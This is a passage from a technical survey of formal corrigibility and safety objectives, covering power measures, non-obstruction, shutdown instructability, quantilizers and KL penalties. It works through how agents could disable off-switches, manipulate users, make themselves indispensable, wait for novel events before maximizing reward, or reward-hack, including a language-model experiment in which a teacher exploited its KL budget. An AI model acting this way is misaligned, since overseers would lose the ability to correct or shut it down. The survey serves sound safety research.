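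Dropping the random-values term would make obedience worth 1 and the ruin strategy 0.8, so the AI would obey. Harms objects that the AI may then serve typical values whenever an order is ambiguous. Suppose gathering resources is worth 0.5 by all ten sets of values, and the person gives an order that fits three of the ten equally well. Bringing about the favourite outcome of one of those three is worth only ⅓ on average, so the AI gathers resources instead. It would still have a reason to help people express themselves clearly, since obeying a clear order is worth 1, but it might accumulate a lot of power while it waits for one.

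The subtraction had prevented this, because an outcome that is equally good by everyone's values adds the same amount to both terms and so gains the AI nothing. If a designer tries to keep that protection by giving the random-values term a smaller weight, ruin still scores higher than obedience at any weight above about 0.18 with ten sets of values, and above about 0.002 with a thousand. Calculating the random-values term in a world where the AI does nothing wouldn't help either. The AI could no longer lower the term, but the term would be a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

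The other repair keeps the subtraction but makes the person's action and values unrelated in both terms. If z is a third random set of values, the random-values term becomes

E[ v(o(a(w), z)) ]

In this term too, the action and the values now match only one time in ten. For the ruin strategy, the term is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01, and power is 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.81. Obedience is still worth 0.9, so the repair defeats this strategy. But Harms was dissatisfied because the formula had become more complicated, still contained the minus sign and didn't seem to capture what power means.

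The minus sign is a concern because, as Harms's original essay mentioned, an AI could also increase power by making the outcome that suits one set of values as bad as possible by all the others. Suppose there are ten sets of values, and the AI can deliver a version of each set's favourite outcome that is worth 1 by that set and −1 by the other nine. The own-values term is 1, the random-values term is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and power is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8. The AI can do this without reading anyone's values, so hiding them from it makes no difference.

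| What the AI does | Original formula | No subtraction | Action and values unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ruins the world when action and values match | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Obeys spitefully | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

Spiteful obedience gives people what they ask for, but it is disastrous if they ask for the wrong thing or later change their minds, which is when they most need to correct an AI. Dropping the subtraction removes the reward for spite but doesn't give the AI any reason to avoid it.

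Harms decided to discard the formula except as a cautionary tale, and added a note to *0. CAST*, the introduction to the original essays, saying that the formula had "failed catastrophically". Harms still thinks corrigibility should be an AI's only goal.

Some months before the follow-up essay, Potham and Harms (2025) proposed five approaches to training language models for corrigibility in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. One was to reward agents in simulated environments according to a formal measure, for which they cited Harms's work, and then use successful runs as training data. If the measure had been the flawed formula, the most successful runs could have been those in which an agent found the loophole.

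The other approaches rely mainly on examples, feedback and existing safety techniques. In one example from Potham and Harms, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door because spoiled food can't be restored, and tells the person in case they left it open on purpose. Harms's original essay had already recommended collecting such examples instead of training on the formula, because people are more likely to spot subtle incorrigibility in a concrete case than to write an equation that rules it out.

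### Information about the AI's later policy

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, had earlier proposed a measure with no values in it at all. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), Turner measures how much a person's policy now determines which policy the AI will have later:

corrigibility = max I( human policy at time t ; AI policy at time n )

I is mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the policies the person could think of and follow.

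In the switch example, suppose a press replaces the agent's policy with one that does nothing. The person can press the switch or not, and each choice leads to a different later policy, so the measure is 1 bit. If the agent disables the switch, its later policy is the same either way and the measure is 0. The measure doesn't depend on how much the task is worth or how often people press the switch. If people could install any of ten policies, the measure would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

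This measure has no random-values term to lower, so the AI can't increase it just by making the world worse for people with other values. But it measures something different from Harms's power. A fixed policy that copies whatever the person does scores 0, because the person can't change the policy itself. Alice's perfectly reliable servants would also score 0 if she couldn't give them new policies.

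Turner's measure also doesn't account for what the person can use their control for. If the switch were wired backwards, so that pressing it kept the agent running and not pressing it stopped the agent, the measure would still be 1 bit. Turner points out that an AI could even kill the person just before adopting the policy they had asked for, and still count as highly corrigible.

*ReSteer* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about robots that follow instructions. If the instructions carry little information about a robot's actions in some situation, people can't reliably steer the robot in that situation. High information doesn't guarantee that they can, so the share of situations with high information is only an upper limit on how steerable the robot is.

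One reader of Turner's essay raised a further objection by imagining 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the good policies counts as about 100 bits, and one among the bad policies as about 166. An AI therefore scores as more corrigible when people can choose only among bad policies than when they can choose only among good ones. The reader suggested giving more weight to changes that people might want, but that requires the designer to know something about what people value.

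Another reader worried about how an AI might maximize the measure. It could let people change how it behaves in situations that never arise, which adds information without giving them any useful control. It could also attach terrible conditions to useful changes, such as obeying only people who first agree to be tortured. The measure takes a maximum, so these changes count in full even if nobody would accept the conditions. Fixing Q in advance and taking a maximum both stop the AI from gaining by altering what people are likely to do, but they make it indifferent to whether people would ever use the control it offers.

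Manipulation is another gap. Turner treats persuasion as harmless because people can still choose to ignore it, while manipulation overrides their policy. If the AI manipulates everyone into the same policy, the measure falls to zero. But in Turner's example, the environment's rules specify which of the AI's actions are manipulative. One critic replied that a designer would have to write such rules for the real world too, and the AI could exploit anything the designer forgot.

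Turner agreed that most of these were good points, but replied that the essay was meant to measure one part of corrigibility and had never proposed the measure as a goal. The essay warns that a smart AI could not safely optimize the measure.

### Goals within reach

Turner based the measure on an older idea, also called empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information a person's actions can carry about the later state of the world. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measure how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals. An AI that ruins the world leaves people able to attain almost none of them, so it should score badly.

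These measures also use a model of how people behave, which can account for what people know about the AI's actions, what they expect others to do, and how imperfectly they reason. For example, a control panel would add little to people's power if nobody knew its password. The designer therefore needs a good model of people but doesn't have to decide which goals are worthwhile, since the measures are meant to cover almost anything a person might want.

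An AI can still empower one person at another's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares a trained assistant with a reference assistant and looks for actions that increase the user's empowerment while reducing a bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses such actions often enough, the bystander ends up with less power than they would have with the reference assistant. Harms's formula counts only the power of the people the AI serves, so it would not penalize the AI for disempowering anyone else.

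## Comparing outcomes with those of a switched-off agent

A designer can ask that people do no worse with the AI on than with it off, which is a more modest goal than having the AI maximize people's power. Some impact penalties also use a switched-off or idle agent as their reference, but they penalize differences in the state of the world. This approach compares how well things turn out for people, so an AI is not penalized for changing the world for the better.

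### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Alexander Turner called an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on leaves people at least as able to achieve every goal in the set. Let P be a goal that people might hold. V_P(on) is how well things turn out, judged by P, when people who hold P pursue it with the AI running. V_P(off) is the same with the AI off. The condition is

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in the set

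Suppose a person owns a plot of land and might want a garden or a workshop on it. Without help, they could build either one to a standard worth 6.

| AI | Value if they want a garden | Value if they want a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 6 | 6 |
| Always builds a garden | 10 | 0 |
| Builds what the person asks for | 9 | 9 |
| Starts a garden, but stops if told to | 10 | 5 |

Only the AI that builds what the person asks for is non-obstructive. The last AI obeys a stop order and does better on average than the switched-off agent, but it fails the test because someone who wants a workshop has to clear away half a garden first, and gains on other goals can't make up for that loss.

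The AI follows a single policy in all these cases, while the person acts differently depending on what they want. An AI can therefore meet the requirement for many goals at once by letting people's actions decide the outcome. The very cautious objective that Carroll and colleagues considered also requires every set of preferences to favour the result over inaction. But that objective evaluates the same course of events under every set of preferences, so often only doing nothing qualifies.

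Non-obstruction also covers manipulation without defining it. If an AI adviser gets people to buy blue shoes whatever colour they wanted, it obstructs everyone who wanted another colour. But non-obstruction differs from corrigibility. An AI that never resists correction may still do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it, and an AI that hides from people and does nothing is non-obstructive even though nobody can correct it. Turner meant the idea to explain why people want corrigibility, not to serve as a goal for an AI.

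One critic pointed out that refusing all trade-offs can be harmful. Suppose people can't yet tell which of two goals they really hold. Without the AI, they would follow a plan that works perfectly for the first goal but only 40 percent as well as possible for the second. The AI could tell them about a plan that would work 99 percent as well for the first goal and far better for the second. But a rule against all trade-offs forbids this, because people would adopt the plan and lose 1 percent on the first goal. Turner agreed and suggested allowing a small loss. If the AI only has to preserve 98 percent of the switched-off value for each goal, it can reveal the plan.

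### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt formalize the comparison with shutdown in *Human Control*. An agent makes a decision, a person either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. It counts as shut down only if all its helpers have stopped too. The person ends up with utility U, and U_off is the utility they would have had if the agent had shut down after its first decision.

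An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: it would be certain to shut down if the person asked, even in situations where they don't ask.
- Vigilance: it ensures that the person asks whenever, given what they can see, they should expect U to be lower than U_off.
- Caution: the expected value of U_off is at least 0, where 0 is a level of utility that the designer treats as neutral.

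*Human Control* proves that such an agent benefits the person, meaning that the expected value of U is at least 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The expected value of U is therefore at least that of U_off, which is at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

The running example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping people talking. Suppose half its users gain 1 from a conversation and the other half lose 1. A chatbot that manipulates nobody and stops on request gives users ½ on average. Another chatbot might manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It also stops exactly when it should, a weaker property that Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. But if a user came to care only about being obeyed,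 the second chatbot would give them −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

This difference matters for their main theorem, which confirms a conjecture by Michael Dennis. The theorem states that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in people's goals and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. To prove one direction, suppose there is some chance that the agent would disobey, and consider a person whose goal attaches a loss to being disobeyed. However small the chance, a large enough loss makes the agent worse than shutdown for that person. A lapse in vigilance has the same effect. The conditions therefore have to hold with certainty, which is difficult for a real agent and supervisor to achieve.

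Comparing outcomes with those of a switched-off agent still permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If people are better off overall, a vigilant person does not have to stop it.

### Earlier algorithms by the same standard

Utility indifference meets these conditions only under strong assumptions. The agent's indifference must happen to leave people vigilant, and the agent must still be able to shut down whatever it started earlier. The agent plans as if no shutdown request will come, so it may build helpers that nobody can stop.

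Causal indifference, a variant from 2016, fixes this part. The agent maximizes

E[ task reward, if nobody asks for shutdown ] + E[ shutdown reward, if somebody asks ]

where each request, or lack of one, is imposed from outside the model. The agent prepares for both cases and gains nothing by making either more likely, so it avoids building helpers that won't stop. *Human Control* classes it as a special case of the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues later described.

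But an agent with no reason to influence requests may also have no reason to keep people informed. Suppose the chatbot earns a little extra reward by making a misleading remark. The remark also leads half the users who would be better off stopping not to ask. Both kinds of indifferent agent make the remark, because neither takes the missing requests into account. If continuing is worth 1 to half the users and −4 to the other half, the remark lowers the average from 0.5 to ½ × 1 − ¼ × 4 = −0.5, which is worse than shutdown.

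In another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximize the person's utility while learning what it is. This works if the agent's model of people is right. But the agent may manipulate someone because it believes it can still work out their real wishes from their distorted answers. If the manipulation distorts those answers in a way the agent doesn't expect, the agent pursues the wrong goal and does worse than if it had shut down.

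Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximizes the task reward and imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. It returns a shutdown-instructable policy whenever one exists. However, vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, and *Human Control* acknowledges that a designer who could write that down could simply have the agent maximize it. The paper suggests approximations, such as attainable utility preservation for caution and debates between AI advisers for vigilance.

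Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit assumes that the person is vigilant and that immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value, but he doesn't require the agent to ensure either condition. He needs these assumptions because, as he proves, corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an agent can obey an inattentive person and do harm, or ignore its switch and do good. In his single-round version, the value of shutdown depends only on a state that the agent didn't choose, so caution is a property of the situation, not of the agent's behaviour.

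### Leaving every decision to a person

A switched-off agent takes no part in the work. Another possible reference is an agent that is present but hands every decision to a human.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that can occasionally ask an adviser to choose an action. The adviser helps in worlds with traps (irreversible mistakes), because an agent can't safely learn about a trap by falling into it. Kosoy could bound such an agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, without assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again.

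In 2021 Kosoy proposed using the human as the standard instead. An AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. For each possible world, let V_user be the expected value, by the user's own judgement, if the AI always delegates, and V_AI the expected value under the AI's policy. The requirement is

E[ max( V_user − V_AI, 0 ) ] ≤ ε

where the average is over the worlds the AI considers possible, and ε is a small tolerance. It has to hold whenever somebody chooses to measure the outcome.

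Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the user alone would achieve 6 in either. The AI would achieve 20 in one and 4 in the other. Its average of 12 is twice the user's, but its expected shortfall is ½ × 2 = 1, so it fails Kosoy's condition if ε is below 1. The condition limits trades between possible worlds, much as non-obstruction rules out trades between goals.

An AI can always meet this standard by delegating everything to the user, which makes it safe but useless. To do better, it could depart briefly from what the user would probably have done and then hand control back. The standard is also low when the user would probably fail alone, and people most want help with those tasks.

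### How bad is worse than off?

A robot that knocks over a vase and an AI that destroys a city both leave people worse off than a switched-off agent would. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference values to distinguish the two cases.

Their baseline value, V_base, is the total value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. It starts from the state of the world at the moment when the agent becomes available, and includes what people would go on to do without it. Their orthogonal value, V_orth, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Many such courses are possible, so they take the one whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

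V ≤ η · V_orth + (1 − η) · V_base

At η = 0, the definition requires only that V be no better than the baseline. At η = 1, the agent has wiped out the whole advantage people had gained from their efforts and favourable conditions. The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is the higher of the two.

In their example, a 48-by-48 grid has one square that people want to be near and one they want to avoid. People have already brought the state of the world fairly close to the good square, and without the agent they would usually move it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to people's preferences is as likely to pass near the bad square as the good one. An agent that achieved a value of 2 would lose 5.8 of the 7.8, so its performance would be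 η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.74.

Losing your place on a grid is a minor loss, so Marklund and colleagues also consider Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or empty air, but a program that describes a city anyone wanted would have to be much longer. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline. It is also far above the worst case, because a short program is equally unlikely to produce a city that the player would hate. They chose the orthogonal value over the worst case because the usual worry about AI is that it will be indifferent to what people want, not malicious.

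The Minecraft argument is informal, but they prove a related result. If desirable outcomes make up a tiny share of what programs of any given length produce, a sufficiently simple distribution chosen without regard to people's preferences is unlikely to produce one. The result doesn't rule out a strange programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

The definition averages over everything the designer is unsure about, including people's goals. If both goals were equally likely, the AI that starts a garden but stops when told to would average 7.5, which is better than the baseline of 6, even though the AI is obstructive. An agent with a 10 percent chance of reducing the value from 6 to 0 and a 90 percent chance of raising it to 8 would average 7.2, so its performance isn't catastrophic by this definition, despite the considerable risk of catastrophe.

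### When people come to depend on the AI

The outcome of switching an AI off can change while the AI is running. Suppose a town's engineers run its water supply and achieve a value of 6 a year. The town installs an AI to do the job, and the engineers leave. Ten years later, the AI delivers only 2 a year, but switching it off would leave the town with 1. Because the AI does better than switching it off today would, a vigilant person has no reason to ask it to stop. The AI can therefore be perfectly obedient and never be asked to stop.

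*Human Control* includes caution as a condition to prevent an agent from making itself indispensable in this way. Non-obstruction as defined there has no such condition. But whether the AI fails the caution condition depends on where the designer sets zero, and Carey and Everitt allow the designer to set it at whatever level they require. If zero means no water at all, the switched-off value of 1 is acceptable. If zero is the town's level before the AI, the switched-off value is 1 − 6 = −5 and the AI fails.

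An obvious repair is to fix the comparison at the moment when people first turn the AI on. Turner's inequality does this if the designer applies it once, at that moment, and so does the baseline value of Marklund and colleagues. An AI that delivers 2 then fails, because the town could have had 6. But an AI that delivers 7 passes, even if the town can no longer manage without it:

| AI delivers | Value if switched off today | At least as good as off today? | At least as good as the original 6? | Off today still worth 6? |
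|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the town is better off than before but would lose 6 by switching the AI off, so people who discovered a flaw in the AI might have to put up with it. To reach the third row, somebody has to keep engineers in practice. The switched-off outcome therefore has to be compared with the fixed baseline, as well as the outcome the AI delivers.

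The original comparison also gives poor advice once the damage is done. If the only outcomes now available to the town are 2 with the AI and 1 without it, both fall short of 6, but the town should keep the AI running while it trains new engineers. The original comparison is useful for deciding whether to install the AI, but deciding whether to switch it off today calls for a comparison of today's options.

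The designer also can't just set the baseline at 6, because the value might have changed without the AI. If a drought would have reduced it to 3, an AI that delivers 4 is helping. If the engineers would have raised it to 9, an AI that delivers 7 is leaving the town worse off. The designer needs a forecast of the world without the AI, in which the town might have bought another AI, and after ten years that forecast is mostly guesswork. Turner addresses this kind of problem by limiting the comparison to a set period, perhaps a month, in which people pursue their goals by their own means. But a month is too short to capture the engineers' gradual loss of skills. Harms's one-minute counterfactual similarly misses slow changes in people's values.

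Permitted losses can add up across updates. Suppose the town installs a new version every year, and each version only has to preserve 98 percent of what the town would have with that version off. If each version lowers the switched-off value by the permitted 2 percent, that value falls from 6 to about 4 after 20 years, even though every version passes. "First activation" therefore has to mean the first activation of any AI in that role, so the forecast has to cover an even longer period.

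### People, goals and a safe shutdown

All these comparisons require a model of what people would do with and without the AI. Suppose an AI gives the landowner a machine that produces a garden worth 10 if used perfectly and ruins the plot otherwise. If the model assumes perfect use, the AI passes. But if the owner would use it correctly only half the time, they can expect 5, which is less than the 6 they could have had alone. If the model instead overestimates what people could do without the AI, a helpful AI fails.

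The designer also has to decide which goals count. If the list of goals is too short, the AI is free to ruin whatever is missing from it. Listing every possible goal doesn't work either, because one possible goal is that nobody ever activates an AI, and any active AI obstructs that. Most designers would also want an AI to obstruct some goals, such as a torturer's. Marklund and colleagues replace the list with a probability distribution over goals, but the designer still has to choose the distribution.

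The comparison is useful only if shutdown itself is safe. If an AI runs an electricity network and stopping it would cause a blackout, the switched-off outcome is terrible and almost any behaviour looks good by comparison. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) deals with this by allowing designers to count only harmless shutdowns as safe, although its definition of shutdown lets an agent resist for a while as long as it stops later. Switching off an AI may also achieve little if it has passed its work to other agents. *Human Control* says shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence and return control to people responsibly. For the electricity network, that means operators who can take over and equipment that works without the AI.

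## Learned policies as the reference

A designer can learn a reference policy from data instead of writing it by hand. The reference might be a model that imitates people at work, or a language model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. Unlike a policy of doing nothing, a learned reference can keep a moving car on the road and can already do the task moderately well. The agent may improve on the reference but has to stay close to it.

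### The best tenth of the reference's actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. The fraction and the random pick both weight each action by how often the reference takes it. When q is 1, the agent imitates the reference. As q approaches 0, it picks the best action the reference would ever take.

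Suppose the reference in the switch example disables the switch 1 percent of the time. Disabling is worth 9 and leaving the switch alone is worth 5, so disabling ranks first. The best tenth of the reference's behaviour then consists of that 1 percent plus another 9 percent in which it leaves the switch alone. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore disables the switch 10 percent of the time. In general, if π₀(a) is how often the reference takes action a, then

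probability of a ≤ π₀(a) / q

This limit doesn't depend on the reward. Even if the task is worth 100, the agent disables the switch only 10 percent of the time.

But the limit helps only if the reference rarely disables the switch. If the reference disables it 30 percent of the time, the best tenth of its behaviour consists entirely of disabling the switch, so the quantilizer always does it. The formula then allows a probability of up to 300 percent, so the limit has no effect. A reference that chose between the two actions at random, like some of the defaults discussed earlier, would be even worse.

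Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. Repetition can, for instance, make an agent more likely to disable the switch. Suppose disabling it requires three steps, and the reference policy takes each step independently 10 percent of the time. The reference policy then completes all three once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately may take each step whenever it can, and so always disable the switch. An agent that quantilizes over whole plans disables it at most 1 percent of the time, but has to compare whole plans in advance.

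Best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, has a similar limit. The developer samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, so no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was in a single sample. If the reference disables the switch 1 percent of the time, at least one of ten samples will disable it 9.6 percent of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes scoring unfamiliar answers more pessimistically and proves that this helps in a deliberately simplified setting.

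### Harms that the reward leaves out

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a part the designer omitted. If the omitted part is never positive and the reference loses k from it on average, a quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. For example, if disabling the switch does omitted harm of 100, a reference that disables it 1 percent of the time loses 1 on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 10.

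The guarantee fails if actions can also have large unstated benefits. Suppose the reference disables the switch 1 percent of the time, with an unstated harm of 1,000, and calls a supervisor 1 percent of the time, with an unstated benefit of 1,000. These cancel, so the reference's average unstated harm is zero. If calling the supervisor earns little stated reward, the quantilizer stops doing it and disables the switch 10 percent of the time, for an average unstated harm of 100. Carey proves that when unstated harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

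Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, all with rewards that were easy to exploit. In the pinball game, for instance, a maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Judged by what the designer wanted, the quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. However, they clearly beat imitation on only one task and did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

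### Charging for distance

The usual method in language-model training is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of distance that Harms used for people's values. The agent maximizes

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the total reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this score, which is a standard result:

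π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( R(a) / β )

The agent therefore starts from the reference's odds of disabling the switch and multiplies them by e^(A/β), where A is the advantage of disabling. In the switch example, the reference's odds are 1 to 99 and the advantage is 4. With β at 1, the odds become 54.6 to 99, so the agent disables the switch about 36 percent of the time. With β at 2, it does so about 7 percent of the time.

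| Case | Top-10% quantilizer disables | KL weight 1 | KL weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference disables 1% of the time | 10% | 36% | 7% |
| Reference disables 30% of the time | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Reference disables 1%, task worth 100 | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the last row, disabling the switch is worth 49 more than leaving it alone, and the penalty is far too small to deter it. The designer would have to raise β to 24.5 to bring the rate of disabling back to 7 percent. Impact penalties have the same weakness.

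A good learned reference has one advantage over a reference that does nothing, because it can give the agent a reason to make repairs. Suppose a storm breaks the switch after the task is finished, repairing it reduces the reward by 1, and the reference repairs it 99 percent of the time. The top-10% quantilizer repairs it 90 percent of the time, and the agent with a KL weight of 1 repairs it 97 percent of the time. Most of the earlier references give an agent no reason to repair it.

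Staying close to a reference also limits how much an agent can outperform it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes would reduce its performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

### Imitators in new situations

Both methods keep the agent close to a model that imitates people, but it is the people whom the designer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the model without behaving like the people.

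Suppose trusted operators would never disable the switch, but an imitator gives that action a probability of 1 percent because its limited data don't rule it out. The operators' divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitator is a good one by the usual standard. An agent that disables the switch 1 percent of the time matches the imitator exactly and receives no penalty. Its divergence from the operators is infinite, because it does something they would never do.

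The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that might be producing the operators' actions. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's initial weight. For every program, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some new event happens and then starts maximizing reward. Let Δ be the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so data can't change their relative weights. The imitator therefore keeps at least about 2^(−Δ) of its probability on a sudden switch to maximizing reward.

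An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event before it starts maximizing reward. It then incurs the penalty for that change only once, at most Δ bits, however long it goes on maximizing reward. If Δ is 20, the penalty is about 14 in the units used above. With β at 1, a penalty of 14 would deter an agent from disabling its switch to gain 4, but not to gain 49.

More data hardly helps, because the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex only very slowly as the imitator sees more. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

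A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that the reference policy never takes. Some other distance measures would be worse because they lack this property. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1 on that distance, an agent could disable the switch 10 percent of the time even if the reference never did.

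### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. In each run, they trained the teacher with a fixed KL allowance, either 10 or 20, for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

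With the larger allowance, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its allowance at the start, because once a conversation contained several empty replies, the original model assigned a higher probability to more of them. With an allowance of 10, the teacher used the same strategy with moderate success.

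With a KL allowance of 10, an agent can always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's worries with repeated silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above the one with the smaller allowance 85 percent of the time, and above the one with the larger allowance 89 percent of the time.

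In longer conversations with the same total allowance, silence was at least as frequent, although the average penalty per token was lower. Developers should therefore look at the total divergence over a task rather than the average per token. A long-running agent can do a lot with one unusual decision, such as disabling its off switch, even if years of ordinary work follow.

The experiment shows that a model can give too much probability to simple behaviour that would be rare in people, and that training can find and amplify that behaviour. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the silent policy was simple for a different reason than the one the theorem gives, and both the model and its training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

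### Asking for help when the data runs out

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the operators and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If the probability that the operators would disable the switch is 0, 1 and 3 percent under three models, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities of all the actions may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

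If the set contains the true model, any policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the operators. So if the operators would never disable the switch, an agent with a finite KL limit would never disable it either. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and a small collection of models might all make the same mistake.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the distance penalty but keeps the idea of getting help. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. Once it has grown used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar plans that might lead to a large loss. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L at 99, an agent that normally expects a reward of 1 would hand over control when its best plan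 had a 2 percent chance of leading to rewards of −99 from then on.

The agent also follows a mentor at random times, so that it learns to do about as well as the best mentor. It does this less and less often, so unlike an agent that always delegates, it eventually makes almost all its own decisions. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that when the agent acts on its own plans, it won't be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event. If disabling a switch counts as simple, the agent won't choose to do it until a mentor has. But once a mentor has disabled a switch for a good reason, such as maintenance, this guarantee no longer prevents the agent from disabling one for a bad reason. The agent is also an idealization that no computer could run exactly.

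### Reward hacking relative to a reference

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to define reward hacking, in which an agent does well by its stated reward but badly by what people want. A stated reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does.

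In one traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But cars that maximize average speed block the slip roads onto a motorway, so traffic already on it moves freely while everyone else waits. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the problem doesn't show up in the correlation under normal driving.

The definition compares an agent with the reference policy, while Marklund and colleagues compare it with a world in which nobody deploys it. Suppose the reference achieves 2, the agent achieves 3, and people would have achieved 6 without either. Under the definition, the agent isn't reward hacking, even though people would have done better without it.

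Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference, in units of how much each reward varies under it. A policy's occupancy is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent's occupancy differs from the reference's. The proof requires that the agent never do anything the reference never does.

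The formula subtracts λ · √χ² from the proxy reward, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. In the switch example, suppose disabling the switch has a true value of −100 but still earns a task reward of 9. With the 1 percent reference, the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.36, because they differ only on a rare action. The recommended λ is about 4.7. If the agent raised its rate of disabling from 1 to 2 percent, it would gain 0.04 in task reward and lose about 0.47 to the penalty, so it stays at 1 percent.

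A more valuable task also increases this penalty, because it makes the proxy vary more. But the designer has to know the true reward to calculate r exactly. If the reference disables the switch 30 percent of the time, the correlation becomes negative, so the task reward no longer counts as a proxy and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Which distance to measure

Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare actions much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an agent always disables a switch that the reference disables one time in a million, the KL divergence is about 14, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

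The penalty also depends on whether the designer compares actions or occupancy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent could stay close to the reference's actions, giving only slightly less insulin at each step, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. If an agent breaks its switch, a comparison of actions penalizes the agent at the step when it departs from the reference, much like the stepwise inaction baseline. A comparison of occupancy also counts the time the agent spends afterwards with a broken switch.

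The table shows the median true reward in the tests, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. In the chatbot test, the agent gives a single answer, so comparing actions and comparing occupancy are equivalent.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
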